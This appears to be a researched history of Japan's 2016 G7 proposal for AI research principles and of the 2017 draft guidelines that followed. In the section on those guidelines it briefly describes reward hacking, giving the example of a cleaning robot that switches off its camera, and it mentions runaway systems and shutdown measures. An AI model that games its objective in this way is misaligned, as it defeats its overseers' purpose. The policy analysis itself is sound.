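# Japan's AI principles proposal at the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu

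## How Japan's communications ministry came to draft AI principles

At a two-day G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu in April 2016, Sanae Takaichi, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, asked the other governments to start work on common principles for artificial intelligence (AI) research and development. Japan handed out eight draft principles as a basis for discussion. Governments first adopted joint AI principles three years later, through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and people who write about AI policy remember the Takamatsu meeting mostly because Japan proposed the idea there first.

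The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The group was not created by treaty and has no permanent staff. Its members take turns holding the presidency for a year, and the president sets much of the agenda. Japan held the presidency in 2016. Besides the leaders' summit, ministers hold meetings on single subjects such as finance, energy or, at Takamatsu, information and communications technology (ICT). At these meetings they can agree on a statement, promise to cooperate, assign work to their officials, or ask an international body to take up a question. They cannot make law, and what they sign does not bind parliaments or courts at home. A joint declaration needs the consent of every delegation, so the host cannot outvote the others.

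Lawyers call the product of such meetings soft law, meaning written norms that states or firms are expected to follow but that carry no legal force. Takaichi's ministry, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), distinguished soft law from hard law in slides from the same month. MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議について* (2016) ("On the Conference on Networking among AIs") classifies administrative and criminal regulation as hard law, and agreements among stakeholders and standards set by industry forums as soft law. Soft law is quick to write and easy to revise, and governments that would refuse a treaty will often accept it, but companies can ignore it without legal penalty.

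Japan had its own reasons for preferring non-binding principles. In *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, the legal scholar Souichirou Kozuka describes MIC's work on AI as part of a Japanese habit of "state-induced self-regulation", which officials use when they fear that an early law would stifle a technology but still want the public to trust it. For *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), James Wright interviewed three experts from the committees that wrote Japan's various AI principles. One recalled that some computer scientists thought humans would not be able to control AI in the future, while the legal scholars said they must. Both groups could accept abstract, non-binding wording.

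### The expert groups of 2015 and 2016

Japanese AI researchers began debating ethics before the ministry did. Wright traces the debate to a 2014 scandal at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence over its journal's cover, which showed a humanoid maid holding a broom and a book. After the complaints, Arisa Ema, who studies science and technology as social institutions, persuaded the society to set up an ethics committee. Ema and the committee's chair, the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo, both later joined the ministry's 2016 expert group.

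MIC's own work began in February 2015 with a study group on the future of "intelligent" ICT, chaired by Jun Murai of Keio University. Kozuka counts twelve members, who were engineers, economists and some people from industry, with no lawyers. The group's report of 30 June 2015 discussed the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that AI would reach a "singularity", a point of runaway self-improvement, in 2045. Most members doubted that any machine would match people by then in settings that depend on having a body and a social life, though they thought AI could surpass humans in the longer run. The group considered it certain that machines with powers of judgment and creation that might rival a person's would arrive soon, and it advised the government to base policy on that rather than wait for the larger question to be settled. Principles for research and development came first among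 the five urgent tasks listed in the report, ten months before the Takamatsu meeting.

The successor group first met on 2 February 2016, with Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo as chair and Murai as adviser. Its original title referred to assessing the impact of "ICT intelligentization", but within two meetings it became the Conference on Networking among AIs. It was much larger and more mixed than its predecessor, and its members included philosophers, economists and lawyers. Sources differ on its size. Kozuka gives 47 members, but MIC counted 36 in April. The later *事務局説明資料* ("Secretariat briefing"), which officials prepared for the Conference toward AI Network Society, the group that took over in October 2016, lists 37. One member had left and two had joined, so the ministry's figures are consistent and 37 is the better figure. Two of the 37 were practising attorneys, and six more held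 posts in law faculties or law schools.

MIC put the date of the Takamatsu meeting in the timetable of the Conference on Networking among AIs. The group published its interim report, *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016) ("The Wisdom Network Society That AI Networking Opens Up"), on 15 April, just over ten weeks after its first session and two weeks before the ministers arrived. The eight principles first appeared in this report. A final report, *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016) ("Impacts and Risks of AI Networking"), followed on 20 June, too late for the G7.

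Much of the interim report consists of optimistic forecasts for individual fields, from farming to insurance. Its headline estimate was that AI networking would raise Japan's annual output in 2045 by ¥121 trillion above a baseline of modest growth. The Mitsubishi Research Institute derived this figure from interviews, with as few as five respondents in a sector, and their answers implied a range of ¥44 trillion to ¥188 trillion. The figure measures gross output; the corresponding gain in GDP was ¥68 trillion.

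### AI networking and the Wisdom Network Society

The Conference on Networking among AIs defined an "AI network system" as an information and communications network with AI among its components, and "AI networking" as building and improving such systems. It expected AI networking to pass through four stages.

In the first stage, each AI works without coordinating with any other, though it will probably run over the internet. The group's examples were already familiar in 2016: software that searches case law for a law firm, finds similar medical cases for a doctor, or screens insurance applications. In the second stage, AIs connect to one another, exchange what they have learned and adjust services among themselves. A self-driving car might get road conditions from sensors on nearby poles, and the system would warn the cars behind it in real time. Some AIs would specialise in coordinating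 others with different skills. In the third stage, the network reaches the human body and brain through virtual reality, robotic limbs and devices that decode brain activity, and extends what people can do. MIC's experts later added that this could happen before the second stage was complete. In the fourth stage, people and AI networks coexist. The system always surrounds people, like air, and serves as a capable butler or even something like a friend or relative.

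The group called the form of coexistence it wanted the Wisdom Network Society (*chiren shakai* in Japanese, or WINS). Earlier government plans had promised a "knowledge society", using the character 知, which the group replaced with 智, meaning wisdom and pronounced the same way. It defined intelligence as the function of analysing data and knowledge to produce more of them, which a machine can have. It defined wisdom as the human ability to use that intelligence to deal with things. In a Wisdom Network Society, people would use AI to link up their wisdom and would stay in charge of the AI.

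The vision came with eight ideals. Everyone should share in the benefits, and people should keep their dignity and autonomy. The systems should be transparent and controllable, and many kinds of stakeholders should have a democratic say in them. The other ideals concerned innovation and fair competition, harmony between physical and digital space, lively local communities and the solution of global problems. Kozuka finds the concept too abstract, and perhaps too idealistic, to be an actual policy goal. But he also sees an advantage in it, because the guidelines that grew out of this work were based on a picture of a desirable society and were more than a compromise among interested parties.

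### Why "network"?

It now seems odd that a founding text of AI governance focuses so heavily on networks. The official explanation, given in the Conference toward AI Network Society's *報告書２０１７（案）* (2017) ("Report 2017, draft"), is that an AI system's effects, both good and bad, grow when it connects to the internet and can spread at once to distant places. On this view, rules that covered only individual systems would miss what happens between them.

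A committee member told Wright that three ministries were fighting over who should "own" AI. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry could claim it as an industry, and the ministry for education and science could claim it as a technology. MIC is responsible for telecommunications, so it stressed the network, which the member said was why it spoke of an "AI network society" rather than just "AI". Another interviewee attributed the term to a Japanese way of thinking that separates subject from object less sharply than Western thought does.

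The account of the turf war comes from one anonymous person interviewed in 2021, but much of the other evidence is consistent with it. On 12 April 2016, three days before the interim report appeared, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe called for a national AI roadmap, and the government set up a council to steer the AI research of the same three ministries. The Cabinet had also just adopted a rival vision of the future, the "super-smart society" or Society 5.0, and MIC's experts argued in a long footnote that it did not contradict their own. Kozuka notes that Japanese bureaucrats traditionally thought it indecent to enter another agency's territory, and that MIC ran its expert meetings through its policy research institute rather than a formal council. This informality made it easier for the experts to discuss self-driving cars and medicine, which were other ministries' business.

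The Conference on Networking among AIs acknowledged that some AI runs without a network but treated nearly all AI as part of one, because most systems could connect and probably would. The word "network" therefore excluded almost no AI from the conference's definition. The official reason may still have been sincere, since connected systems do create problems of their own and a telecommunications ministry was well placed to notice them.

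### Two classes of risk

The group divided the risks of AI networking into functional failures, where a system does not work as it should, and harm to rights and interests, where it injures people or institutions. MIC gave examples of each and matched them to the four stages.

| Risk | Example | Stage at which it appears |
|---|---|---|
| **Failures of function** | | |
| Security | Hackers attack a system and nobody notices | 1 |
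| Opacity | Algorithms become so obscure that people cannot control the system properly | 1 |
| Network faults | Many different AIs share a network and produce an event nobody intended | 2 |
| Loss of control | A system runs wild, or a superintelligence emerges | 4 |
| **Harm to rights and interests** | | |
| Accidents | A self-driving car or robot causes an accident through its own decision | 1 |
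| Crime | Terrorists misuse autonomous weapons | 1 |
| Consumer harm | Improper use of AI injures the interests of consumers, young people or the elderly | 1 |
| Privacy | A system infers a person's beliefs, health or future behaviour | 1 |
| Dignity and autonomy | A system steers people's decisions without their seeing it | 3 |
| Democracy and government | A system manipulates how citizens vote | 4 |

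The two classes overlap, as officials later acknowledged, because an accident usually involves both a malfunction and an injury. The group's timing has held up less well. It placed covert influence on people's decisions in the third stage, alongside brain interfaces, and the manipulation of voters in the fourth, although neither requires much more than a recommendation system and a large audience.

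Surprisingly for a communications ministry in 2016, its slides mentioned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. When officials reprinted the table that autumn for the successor group, they kept the reference to a runaway system but dropped superintelligence and a line about how AI that surpasses human intelligence could unsettle human-centred values, perhaps only to save space.

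The group recommended preventing risks whose likelihood and scale experts could estimate. For uncertain risks, it recommended working out several scenarios in advance so that authorities could react quickly.

### The OECD as a model

The interim report ended with a list of fourteen immediate tasks, again starting with principles for research and development. Most of the eight draft principles address a problem listed in the table. For example, transparency addresses opacity, controllability addresses loss of control, and safety addresses accidents. The experts hoped that shared principles would make researchers' work easier and the public more willing to accept AI. They also wanted other countries to consult the principles, and cited the OECD's guidelines on privacy and on information security as models.

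The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, and every G7 country belongs to it. Its governing Council adopts such guidelines as recommendations, which are not legally binding but can still influence national laws. The privacy guidelines of 1980 set out eight short principles, including limits on collecting personal data and on using it for new purposes, and countries including Australia and Japan drew on them when writing their own privacy laws. This precedent was attractive to a ministry that wanted influence abroad and had no treaty to offer.

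The OECD's procedure for drafting guidelines was also attractive. Officials described the drafting history to the Conference toward AI Network Society later in 2016. The privacy guidelines took from early 1978, when the OECD formed an expert group, to September 1980. The cryptography guidelines took less time. The United States proposed them at an expert meeting in February 1996, and the OECD Council adopted them in March 1997. A proposal from one government could therefore become an international text in little more than a year. MIC's experts wanted AI guidelines in the same format as the OECD's, brief principles with a longer explanation attached, because it suited a fast-moving technology. They also wanted the text to be revised as circumstances changed, as the OECD had done with its privacy and security guidelines.

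Taking the lead like this was unusual for Japan, which Kozuka describes as usually reactive and selective when others try to harmonise laws across borders. On the day the interim report came out, The Japan Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Takaichi would present eight principles in Takamatsu and call for deeper discussions involving the OECD.

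## The Takamatsu meeting: what Japan proposed and what the G7 adopted

Takaichi presented the eight principles on 29 April 2016, the first day of the Takamatsu meeting. It was the G7's first meeting of ICT ministers in 21 years. According to MIC's June slides, *Report from G7 Kagawa/Takamatsu ICT Ministers' Meeting* (2016), the previous one was in Brussels in February 1995, when few people in any member country used the internet. The four sessions at Takamatsu covered innovation and economic growth, the free flow of information and cybersecurity, the use of ICT against global problems such as ageing and natural disasters, and international cooperation. AI was on the agenda for the innovation session, along with the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects that connect to the internet.

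Not every government sent a minister. MIC's *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016) lists Takaichi and Motoo Hayashi, the industry minister, for Japan. Ed Vaizey, minister of state for culture and the digital economy, led the British delegation, and Andrus Ansip, a vice-president of the European Commission, led the EU's. The United States sent Catherine Novelli, an under secretary at the State Department. Germany and Italy sent state secretaries, Matthias Machnig and Antonello Giacomelli, while France and Canada sent senior civil servants, Pascal Faure and Éric Dagenais. The two observers were Houlin Zhao, head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and Andrew Wyckoff, who directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation. Wyckoff mattered most to the AI proposal because Japan wanted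 the OECD involved.

Executives, academics and internet organisations held their own conference in Takamatsu on the same day, with speakers from companies including Facebook, Nokia, Hitachi and NTT. Jun Murai, the adviser to MIC's AI expert group, gave a keynote speech and moderated the session on innovation. But MIC's summary, *G7 ICT Multi-stakeholders' Conference in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016), mentions AI only in lists of new technologies and does not mention principles for AI developers.

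The ministers adopted three documents. The Charter for the Digitally Connected World set goals and principles for the next 10 to 15 years. The Joint Declaration was the action plan for carrying them out, and its annex, "G7 Opportunities for Collaboration", listed projects that individual members wanted others to join. The main goal was to bring 1.5 billion more people online by 2020. Outside observers saw this as a meeting about the internet. CircleID's *Reflections on the G7 ICT Ministers Meeting in Japan* (2016), published five days later on a website about internet infrastructure, summed up the declaration in three points: the connected world, shared goals, and the role of companies and civil society in governing the internet.

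### The handout

On its web page of results, *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*, MIC lists the AI proposal after the three adopted documents and labels it "Distributed material". It is a single page, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, and the request on it takes up one sentence. Citing the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as models, Japan wrote that "it is necessary to begin discussions and considerations toward formulating an international guideline". The guideline would consist of principles that people developing "AI to be networked" would take into account. Japan did not ask the ministers to approve the principles themselves, which fill the rest of the page:

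1. Transparency: ensure that people can explain and verify the behaviour of the AI network system. A developer would need some means of showing why a system acted as it did, and of letting others check.
2. User assistance: give consideration to whether the system helps its users and offers them suitable opportunities to make choices.
3. Controllability: ensure that humans can control the system. The handout leaves open whether an off switch would be enough or whether someone must supervise the system as it runs.
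4. Security: ensure that the system is robust and dependable. This goes beyond keeping out hackers, since a system can also fail without an attack.
5. Safety: give consideration to whether the system could endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties. A developer of self-driving cars would have to think of pedestrians as well as passengers. Damage to property is not covered.
6. Privacy: give consideration to whether the system infringes the privacy of users and third parties. The inclusion of third parties is important because an AI system can draw conclusions about people who have never used it.
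7. Ethics: respect human dignity and individual autonomy when conducting the research and development.
8. Accountability: researchers and developers answer to users and others with a stake in the system. Nothing on the page indicates whether this means giving explanations, paying compensation or both.

Under the proposed principles, developers must "ensure" transparency, controllability and security, but need only "give consideration" to user assistance, safety and privacy. The Japanese text makes the same distinction, so it did not arise in translation. Taken literally, the wording gives developers a firmer duty to make a system explainable than to stop it from injuring someone. MIC may have reasoned that developers cannot guarantee what happens once a system is in use, or that existing laws on injury and privacy already provided much of the protection needed, but it gave no reason in the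 handout.

The list also omits much that later became standard. No principle deals with fairness or discrimination. The list does not define AI, distinguish laboratory experiments from products on sale, or offer guidance for cases where two principles conflict, as transparency and privacy can when an explanation would reveal personal data. In the Secretariat briefing of late 2016, MIC officials called the list a *tatakidai*, a rough draft for others to criticise, and described the eight items as the minimum that any set of principles should contain.

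### The adopted texts

AI appears in one of the 34 numbered paragraphs of the G7's Joint Declaration (2016), paragraph 27. There the ministers reaffirmed their commitment to encouraging research and development in "emerging technologies", including the Internet of Things, big data analytics, 5G mobile networks, AI and robotics. They also planned to ensure that their policy frameworks would take account of the wider social and economic implications of these technologies "while remaining technology neutral".

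Technology neutrality, a long-standing idea in telecommunications policy, generally means that rules should address what a service does without favouring or penalising the technology behind it. A guideline written only for AI fits awkwardly with that idea, though the two are not strictly incompatible, since the ministers were describing their own policies and Japan was proposing non-binding advice to developers. Anyone who wanted to resist special rules for AI could still have quoted the ministers' paragraph in support.

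The Declaration does not include any of the eight principles as a principle for AI, though it addresses some of the same concerns in general terms. The ministers welcomed "Privacy by Design", which means building privacy protection into a product from the start, and they supported policies to improve cybersecurity. They also opposed general rules that would force companies to hand over the source code of mass-market software before they could sell it in a country, although they accepted that governments have a legitimate interest in checking such products for security. This position might have conflicted with a demanding version of the transparency principle. Japan's handout did not call for access to source code, but it also did not explain how anyone would verify a system's behaviour.

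The G7's *Charter for the Digitally Connected World* does not mention AI. The nearest passage is a commitment to "facilitate R&D and adoption of emerging technologies", the last item in a list of ways to foster innovation.

The annex comes closer to what Japan wanted. It has roughly 35 entries, on subjects from spam to the digitisation of museum collections, and most begin with the names of the members that support them. In one entry, Japan, Germany and Italy welcomed collaboration to study ICT services that use networked AI, autonomous systems and robotics. The three countries would try to exchange information and views on "possible principles" for developing networked AI, and on the technology's social and economic effects. In the annex's introduction, the G7 as a whole encouraged all members to consider expanding their collaboration on the listed projects.

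The idea of AI principles therefore reached an adopted document, but only as a subject for discussion among three of the seven countries. The words "possible principles" committed nobody to producing any, and the document does not include the content of Japan's list. Britain, Canada, France, the United States and the EU did not sponsor the entry, but this is weak evidence of opposition because most entries have only one sponsor.

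### How far the other governments agreed

After the first day's talks, Takaichi told reporters that she had been "generally supported in calling for further discussion", according to The Japan Times. In its release on the outcomes the next day, MIC wrote "we agreed" about promoting the Internet of Things, opposing unjustified demands that companies store data inside a country, and getting more people online. For AI, it wrote that "Japan proposed" a study of the social and economic impacts, to be linked with discussion of possible principles. MIC made the same distinction in a second English release, *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology* (2016). The ministry would probably have announced an agreement on AI if there had been one.

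The closing press conference supports this reading. According to MIC's transcript, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), Takaichi said that the G7 should lead an effort with the OECD, the ITU and other bodies to assess AI's impact and develop principles for it. She was giving her own impressions as chair. The other seven heads of delegation spoke after her, and none mentioned AI, not even Machnig and Giacomelli, whose countries had joined Japan in the annex's entry on it. Ansip talked about data flows and Novelli about connecting people who were not yet online, while Faure stressed that human rights apply online as well as offline. Machnig's list of subjects for future meetings included competition rules, data ownership and technical standards, but not AI.

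Only Japan's delegation spoke of AI until a reporter from Kyodo News asked Vaizey what he thought of international rules for developing it. Vaizey praised Japan's "very sensible approach" in raising the subject and said the meeting had helped to push AI up the British government's agenda. He added that Britain would like to work with Japan on "refining these principles". This is the only response to the proposal from another government in the transcript. Vaizey was answering a direct question with the host sitting beside him, and his interest in refining the principles did not amount to accepting them.

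Takaichi herself had gone a little further just before that, when the broadcaster NHK asked about Japan's plans. She spoke of "Japan, Germany, and OECD taking the leading role" in assessing AI's impact, and said that development guidelines were under discussion. The OECD has no such role in the adopted documents, and the annex names Italy as the third partner. But the press conference relied on simultaneous interpretation, so the exact wording is not very reliable.

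Japanese officials later described the outcome less cautiously. In the Secretariat briefing, they described Takaichi's proposal as one for international discussion and wrote that the other countries had given their assent (*sandō*) to it, which is consistent with what she told reporters at the time. In a New Year greeting in New Breeze (2017), the magazine of the ITU Association of Japan, Takaichi wrote that Japan had proposed principles "that were accepted following international discussions" among the participating countries. This may only be a loose translation, but it wrongly suggests that the countries accepted the principles themselves rather than the proposal to discuss them.

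The claim has lasted. In March 2026 Takaichi, by then prime minister, sent a message to countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 work on advanced AI that Japan launched in 2023. In *広島 AI プロセス・フレンズグループ第２回対面会合 高市総理メッセージ* (2026) ("Prime Minister Takaichi's Message to the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group"), she recalled that at the 2016 meeting she had called for international discussion and "AI development principles" had been drawn up. The Japanese verb translated here as "drawn up", *torimatomeru*, can mean compiling a text or concluding a negotiation, and the sentence does not make clear who did it. Japan's experts had compiled the principles before the ministers arrived, and the ministers reached no agreement on their content.

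The governments agreed in writing to encourage AI research along with other new technologies, and to consider AI's wider effects. Japan, Germany and Italy also agreed in writing to discuss possible principles. According to Takaichi and MIC, the governments gave general support to further talks, and Vaizey's answer makes this believable. No government adopted the eight principles, and MIC's plans after the meeting reflected this. Its June slides listed the start of discussions on AI principles as work still to be done, and its outline for the G7's follow-up review at the end of the year put those discussions under "Further Challenges".

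### What other governments were doing in 2016

Japan was early, but other governments and parliaments had begun to look at the same questions that spring. On 3 May, three days after the Takamatsu meeting closed, the White House announced four public workshops on AI, as Darrow (2016) reported in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*. The first was at the University of Washington on 24 May, according to the UW Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Officials could hardly have planned the series in three days, so Takamatsu probably did not prompt it.

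The resulting White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 12 October 2016 with 23 recommendations, most of them for American federal agencies. It covers some of the same ground as Japan's handout in far more detail. It is stricter than the handout on control, saying that practitioners should not deploy a system unless they can be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable. It also spends several pages on fairness, which Japan's list omitted. It discusses evidence of racial bias in software that some American judges used to predict reoffending, and explains how a system can discriminate without anyone intending it. For example, a program that learns to spot false names may flag the real names of a small ethnic group because they are rare in the data. The report recommends that federal agencies using AI in important decisions about individuals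 test those systems for effectiveness and fairness.

MIC officials compared the American report's recommendations with their own expert group's list of tasks. They also noted that the report mentioned the G7, the OECD and talks with Japan among the places where the United States had discussed AI. This suggests that Washington had noticed that AI was now a G7 topic, but not that it had adopted Japan's principles.

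The European Parliament was considering binding law. Its legal affairs committee held a hearing on robots and AI in April 2016, and on 31 May the rapporteur, Mady Delvaux, produced a draft report, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016). The file number shows that the procedure began in 2015, so this work did not start with Takamatsu either. Delvaux asked the European Commission to propose rules on who pays when a robot causes harm. She also wanted a register of advanced robots, a European agency for robotics and AI, and a charter that included a code of conduct for engineers. Her ethical principles overlapped with Japan's on dignity, autonomy and privacy, but also covered equality and non-discrimination.

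The draft listed Japan, the United States, China and South Korea as countries already considering or taking regulatory action on robotics and AI. Delvaux cited this as a reason for European rules, since Europe might otherwise have to "live with standards set by others". Japan hoped other countries would consult its principles, but from the start some in Brussels wanted Europe to write its own.

Events in Britain's parliament offer a test of Vaizey's remark that Takamatsu had raised AI on his government's agenda. The House of Commons science committee had opened an inquiry in March 2016, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It took evidence from 12 witnesses and received 67 written submissions. *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the committee's report, appeared on 12 October, the same day as the White House's report. It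 called for a standing commission to identify principles for developing and using AI, a proposal close to Japan's at the G7 but limited to one country.

Vaizey had told the press conference in Takamatsu that Britain would publish a digital strategy within a few months and that he expected it to reflect the G7's discussions. In October the committee complained that the strategy had still not appeared. The committee also listed existing efforts to write ethical rules for AI, including the ethics board at the AI company Google DeepMind, an initiative by the engineers' association IEEE, and the European Parliament's work, but not Japan's proposal.

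## The 2017 guidelines and what replaced them in Japan

Japan took another fifteen months to turn its one-page handout into guidelines that a developer could use. The Conference toward AI Network Society, which first met on 31 October 2016, did this work. By Kozuka's count, it had 34 members and four advisers. One subcommittee drafted the guidelines, while another imagined future uses of AI, such as drones searching for disaster victims, and considered what might go wrong. Companies also took part, and the minutes of a joint subcommittee meeting on 20 July 2017 list representatives of IBM Japan, Google, Microsoft Japan and Hitachi.

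The conference consulted the public twice. The first consultation, from 28 December 2016 to 31 January 2017, covered a list of open questions, and the second, from 14 June to 7 July 2017, covered a full draft. On 13 and 14 March, between the two consultations, MIC held an international forum at the University of Tokyo. Officials came from the OECD, the EU and the American, French, German and Italian governments. Other speakers included Edward Felten, who had played a central part in the White House's work on AI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The forum produced no commitments, but according to the organisers' own summary in the conference's draft Report 2017, participants broadly agreed that non-binding guidance was the right approach, that developers should be accountable for their systems, and that international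 talks should continue.

The Draft AI R&D Guidelines came out on 28 July 2017, as MIC announced in *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). Their full title ends with "for International Discussions", and the conference issued an English version for readers abroad. The preface says that the G7 "agreed" at Takamatsu to keep working towards AI development guidelines, which overstates what the ministers settled there.

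### From "ensure" to "pay attention"

The guidelines start from five "basic philosophies". Everyone should benefit from AI networks while keeping their dignity and autonomy. Governments, companies and users should share the guidelines internationally as soft law. Benefits and risks need a proper balance that respects academic freedom and freedom of expression. The guidelines should favour no particular technology and put no excessive burden on developers. They should also be open to constant revision.

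The 2017 guidelines then set out nine principles, all addressed to developers. The first, collaboration, is new and mainly concerns the benefits of AI networking. Transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy and ethics mainly concern risk, while user assistance and accountability are meant to make AI more acceptable to the public. The other eight headings come from the 2016 handout, but several of the duties under them changed.

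| Principle | 2016 handout | 2017 draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Ensure that people can explain and verify the system's behaviour | Pay attention to whether people can verify its inputs and outputs and explain its judgments |
| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | Pay attention to the system's controllability |
| Security | Ensure that the system is robust and dependable | Pay attention to the system's security |
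| Safety | Give consideration so that the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties | Give consideration so that the system does not harm their lives, bodies or property through actuators or other devices |
| Accountability | Be accountable to users and other stakeholders | Make efforts to be accountable to them |
| Collaboration | No such principle | Pay attention to whether the system can connect to and work with others |

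The 2017 drafters made the handout's duties largely uniform by weakening the stronger ones. The safety principle kept its verb and added protection for property, but it now concerns harm done through actuators (the parts of a machine that produce movement) or similar devices. It clearly covers a robot that drops a load on someone, but apparently not software that gives a patient dangerous advice on a screen.

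The drafters also removed the words "by humans" from the controllability principle. In their comments on the principle, they suggest supervision by humans "or other trustworthy AIs" but do not explain how a developer would establish that an AI is trustworthy.

The comments are nevertheless far more practical than anything in the handout. Before release, developers should test a system in a laboratory or a secure sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They should check that it meets its formal specification and does what people need. Once it is running, someone or something should monitor it and raise warnings, and there should be effective ways to stop it, disconnect it from the network or repair it. The drafters also name two dangers to look for in testing. Learning during use may change the system in ways its developer did not intend, and the system may engage in reward hacking, which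 means formally achieving its goal while defeating the purpose behind it. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might switch off its camera. The guidelines cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, on this point.

The transparency principle is similarly qualified. It applies to systems that could affect people's lives, freedom, privacy or property, and only within reason, given the technology and its use. A footnote adds that developers need not disclose algorithms, source code or training data. This removed the possible conflict with the Takamatsu declaration over source code.

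The comments on ethics partly fill the largest gap in the 2016 list by asking developers to take what measures they can against unfair discrimination caused by prejudice in training data. Fairness did not become a separate principle, although the Tokyo forum had listed it among the important considerations. The comments on collaboration, which did become a principle, call on developers to follow international standards, open up interfaces, and license essential patents on fair terms, all of which would be familiar to any telecommunications regulator.

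The verbs probably softened because the conference had decided what kind of document it was writing. After the first consultation, it made clear that developers would keep certain matters in mind and explain to users and others how they had dealt with them, rather than comply with set standards. One respondent had doubted that anyone could be sure of stopping an AI safely, and wanted instead a principle about which risks society would accept. In its replies, the conference kept controllability but asked developers to attend to it only as far as their technology allowed, and to be open about its limits.

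That answer also suited the drafters. The computer scientists and lawyers among them had disagreed about human control of future AI, and someone who thought control was impossible could still agree to pay attention to it. "We refrained from writing principles in a manner like legal code," one drafter told Wright for *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*. But a developer could then consider a shutdown mechanism, decide that it was impractical, and still have followed the principle.

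### Objections from industry

The longest argument was about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to handle a wide range of tasks as people do. The draft defined AI software as software that changes its own output or program during use, through learning or by other means. The definition was aimed mainly at the specialised AI of the time, but the drafters said it could also include general AI.

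At the July 2017 meeting, IBM Japan's representative objected to covering general AI in the guidelines, arguing that it was a distant prospect and that even non-binding guidelines could in practice restrict or discourage research. Google's representative suggested dealing with general AI separately, at a later date. Takehiro Ohya, a legal scholar, replied that if general AI did not exist, covering it could hardly hinder current work. Because its behaviour would be harder to predict than that of specialised AI, he thought it wiser to include it now and remove it once it had proved safe. Another member feared that without guidelines, company lawyers and university ethics committees would rely on the popular image of general AI as dangerous and be even stricter. A third said that developers who could not support such common-sense principles would make users uneasy.

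General AI stayed in the final text, but IBM won two concessions. The text records IBM's position as a minority opinion, and it describes further debate on the definition as "necessary", where the draft had called it only "expected".

Industry's concerns about a chilling effect had more influence on enforcement. In the first consultation, the conference had suggested that an expert third party could certify AI systems against the principles, using information that developers volunteered. A respondent warned that this would discourage developers and hold back AI. The conference deleted the idea, saying it did not want to seem to be planning a compulsory public scheme. The scheme it had described was voluntary, and it could have made that clearer without dropping the idea. This was the only proposal in the published exchange for an outsider to check whether a developer had followed the principles.

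Members of the public who wanted stricter rules got little of what they asked for. One asked for guidelines requiring that AI remain a tool, carry no weapons and be unable to copy itself. In its draft replies to the second consultation, the conference pointed to the comments on ethics, which refer to international human rights and humanitarian law, and said it had written the controllability principle with risks such as self-replication in mind, but it added no prohibitions. Another respondent thought the controllability principle should be renamed the "risk assessment" principle because its comments were about risk assessment. The conference disagreed, citing the passages on supervision and shutdown.

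In an opinion of 7 May 2018, Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, attacked the definition of AI more sharply. It pointed out that ordinary software routinely changes its output during use. Programs for typing Japanese reorder their suggestions according to the user's earlier choices, and online shops adapt to each customer. The company argued that if the definition was meant to be that wide, the principles should be presented as principles for information systems in general, and that if the real subject was machine learning, experts who understood that technology should lead the discussion. It also warned that debates based on fiction could distract from real risks, citing a story that an MIC team had written about a household robot to picture life in the 2030s.

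The opinion went to a Cabinet Office council, so MIC did not have to answer it. The conference had already explained in its 2017 report that it chose its definition because a system that changes through learning can create risks its developer could not easily foresee or contain. This is a good reason to pay special attention to learning systems, but the definition covers much more. Under a footnote, it also includes software that changes its output by drawing inferences from data or by interacting with its surroundings through sensors. Nearly all modern software does at least one of these, so Preferred Networks had the stronger argument.

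### Self-regulation or ethics-washing?

Kozuka, who sees the guidelines as self-regulation induced by the state, points out that they cover neither legal liability nor enforcement. A lawyer might well see grounds for liability where a developer had skipped the recommended testing. The guidelines recommend safety, security and privacy "by design", but do not cover what should happen if a developer ignores this. Kozuka is also wary of the emphasis on explanation, which could suggest that a developer who has explained how a system works has done enough, and that the user then bears the risk. Accountability normally means more than that, and a provider may have to answer for the results whatever it explained beforehand.

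Kozuka suggests that, even if the state did not want to touch legal responsibility, it may have issued guidelines rather than leave the whole matter to industry because it wanted to give developers a "safe harbour". Following the guidelines would not free a developer from liability, but it could help to show that the developer had acted in good faith. The minutes of July 2017 lend this some support. The drafting subcommittee's technical adviser told IBM that the guidelines were meant to let people continue research and development without worry, and several other members wanted the text to stress that it protected research.

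Wright is harsher, calling Japan's approach to AI ethics "ethics-washing on a national scale", meaning that the state uses ethical principles to look responsible while avoiding change. He argues that the principles are vague and unenforceable, and that they draw attention away from existing discrimination by placing the dangers of AI in the future. He notes that women made up only 13.8 percent of the members who wrote the Cabinet Office's later principles, even though the document looks forward to a society without gender barriers. He also thinks officials valued the principles partly for helping them claim jurisdiction at home and be seen as leaders abroad.

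MIC defended soft law in a 2018 consultation. One respondent, who wanted more investment in AI, opposed ad hoc soft law because companies could not predict it, and asked for well-designed binding rules instead. MIC replied that AI was still in its infancy and that legislating at this stage might stunt its development. It considered sharing good practice and non-binding guidance a better way to build consensus among those involved.

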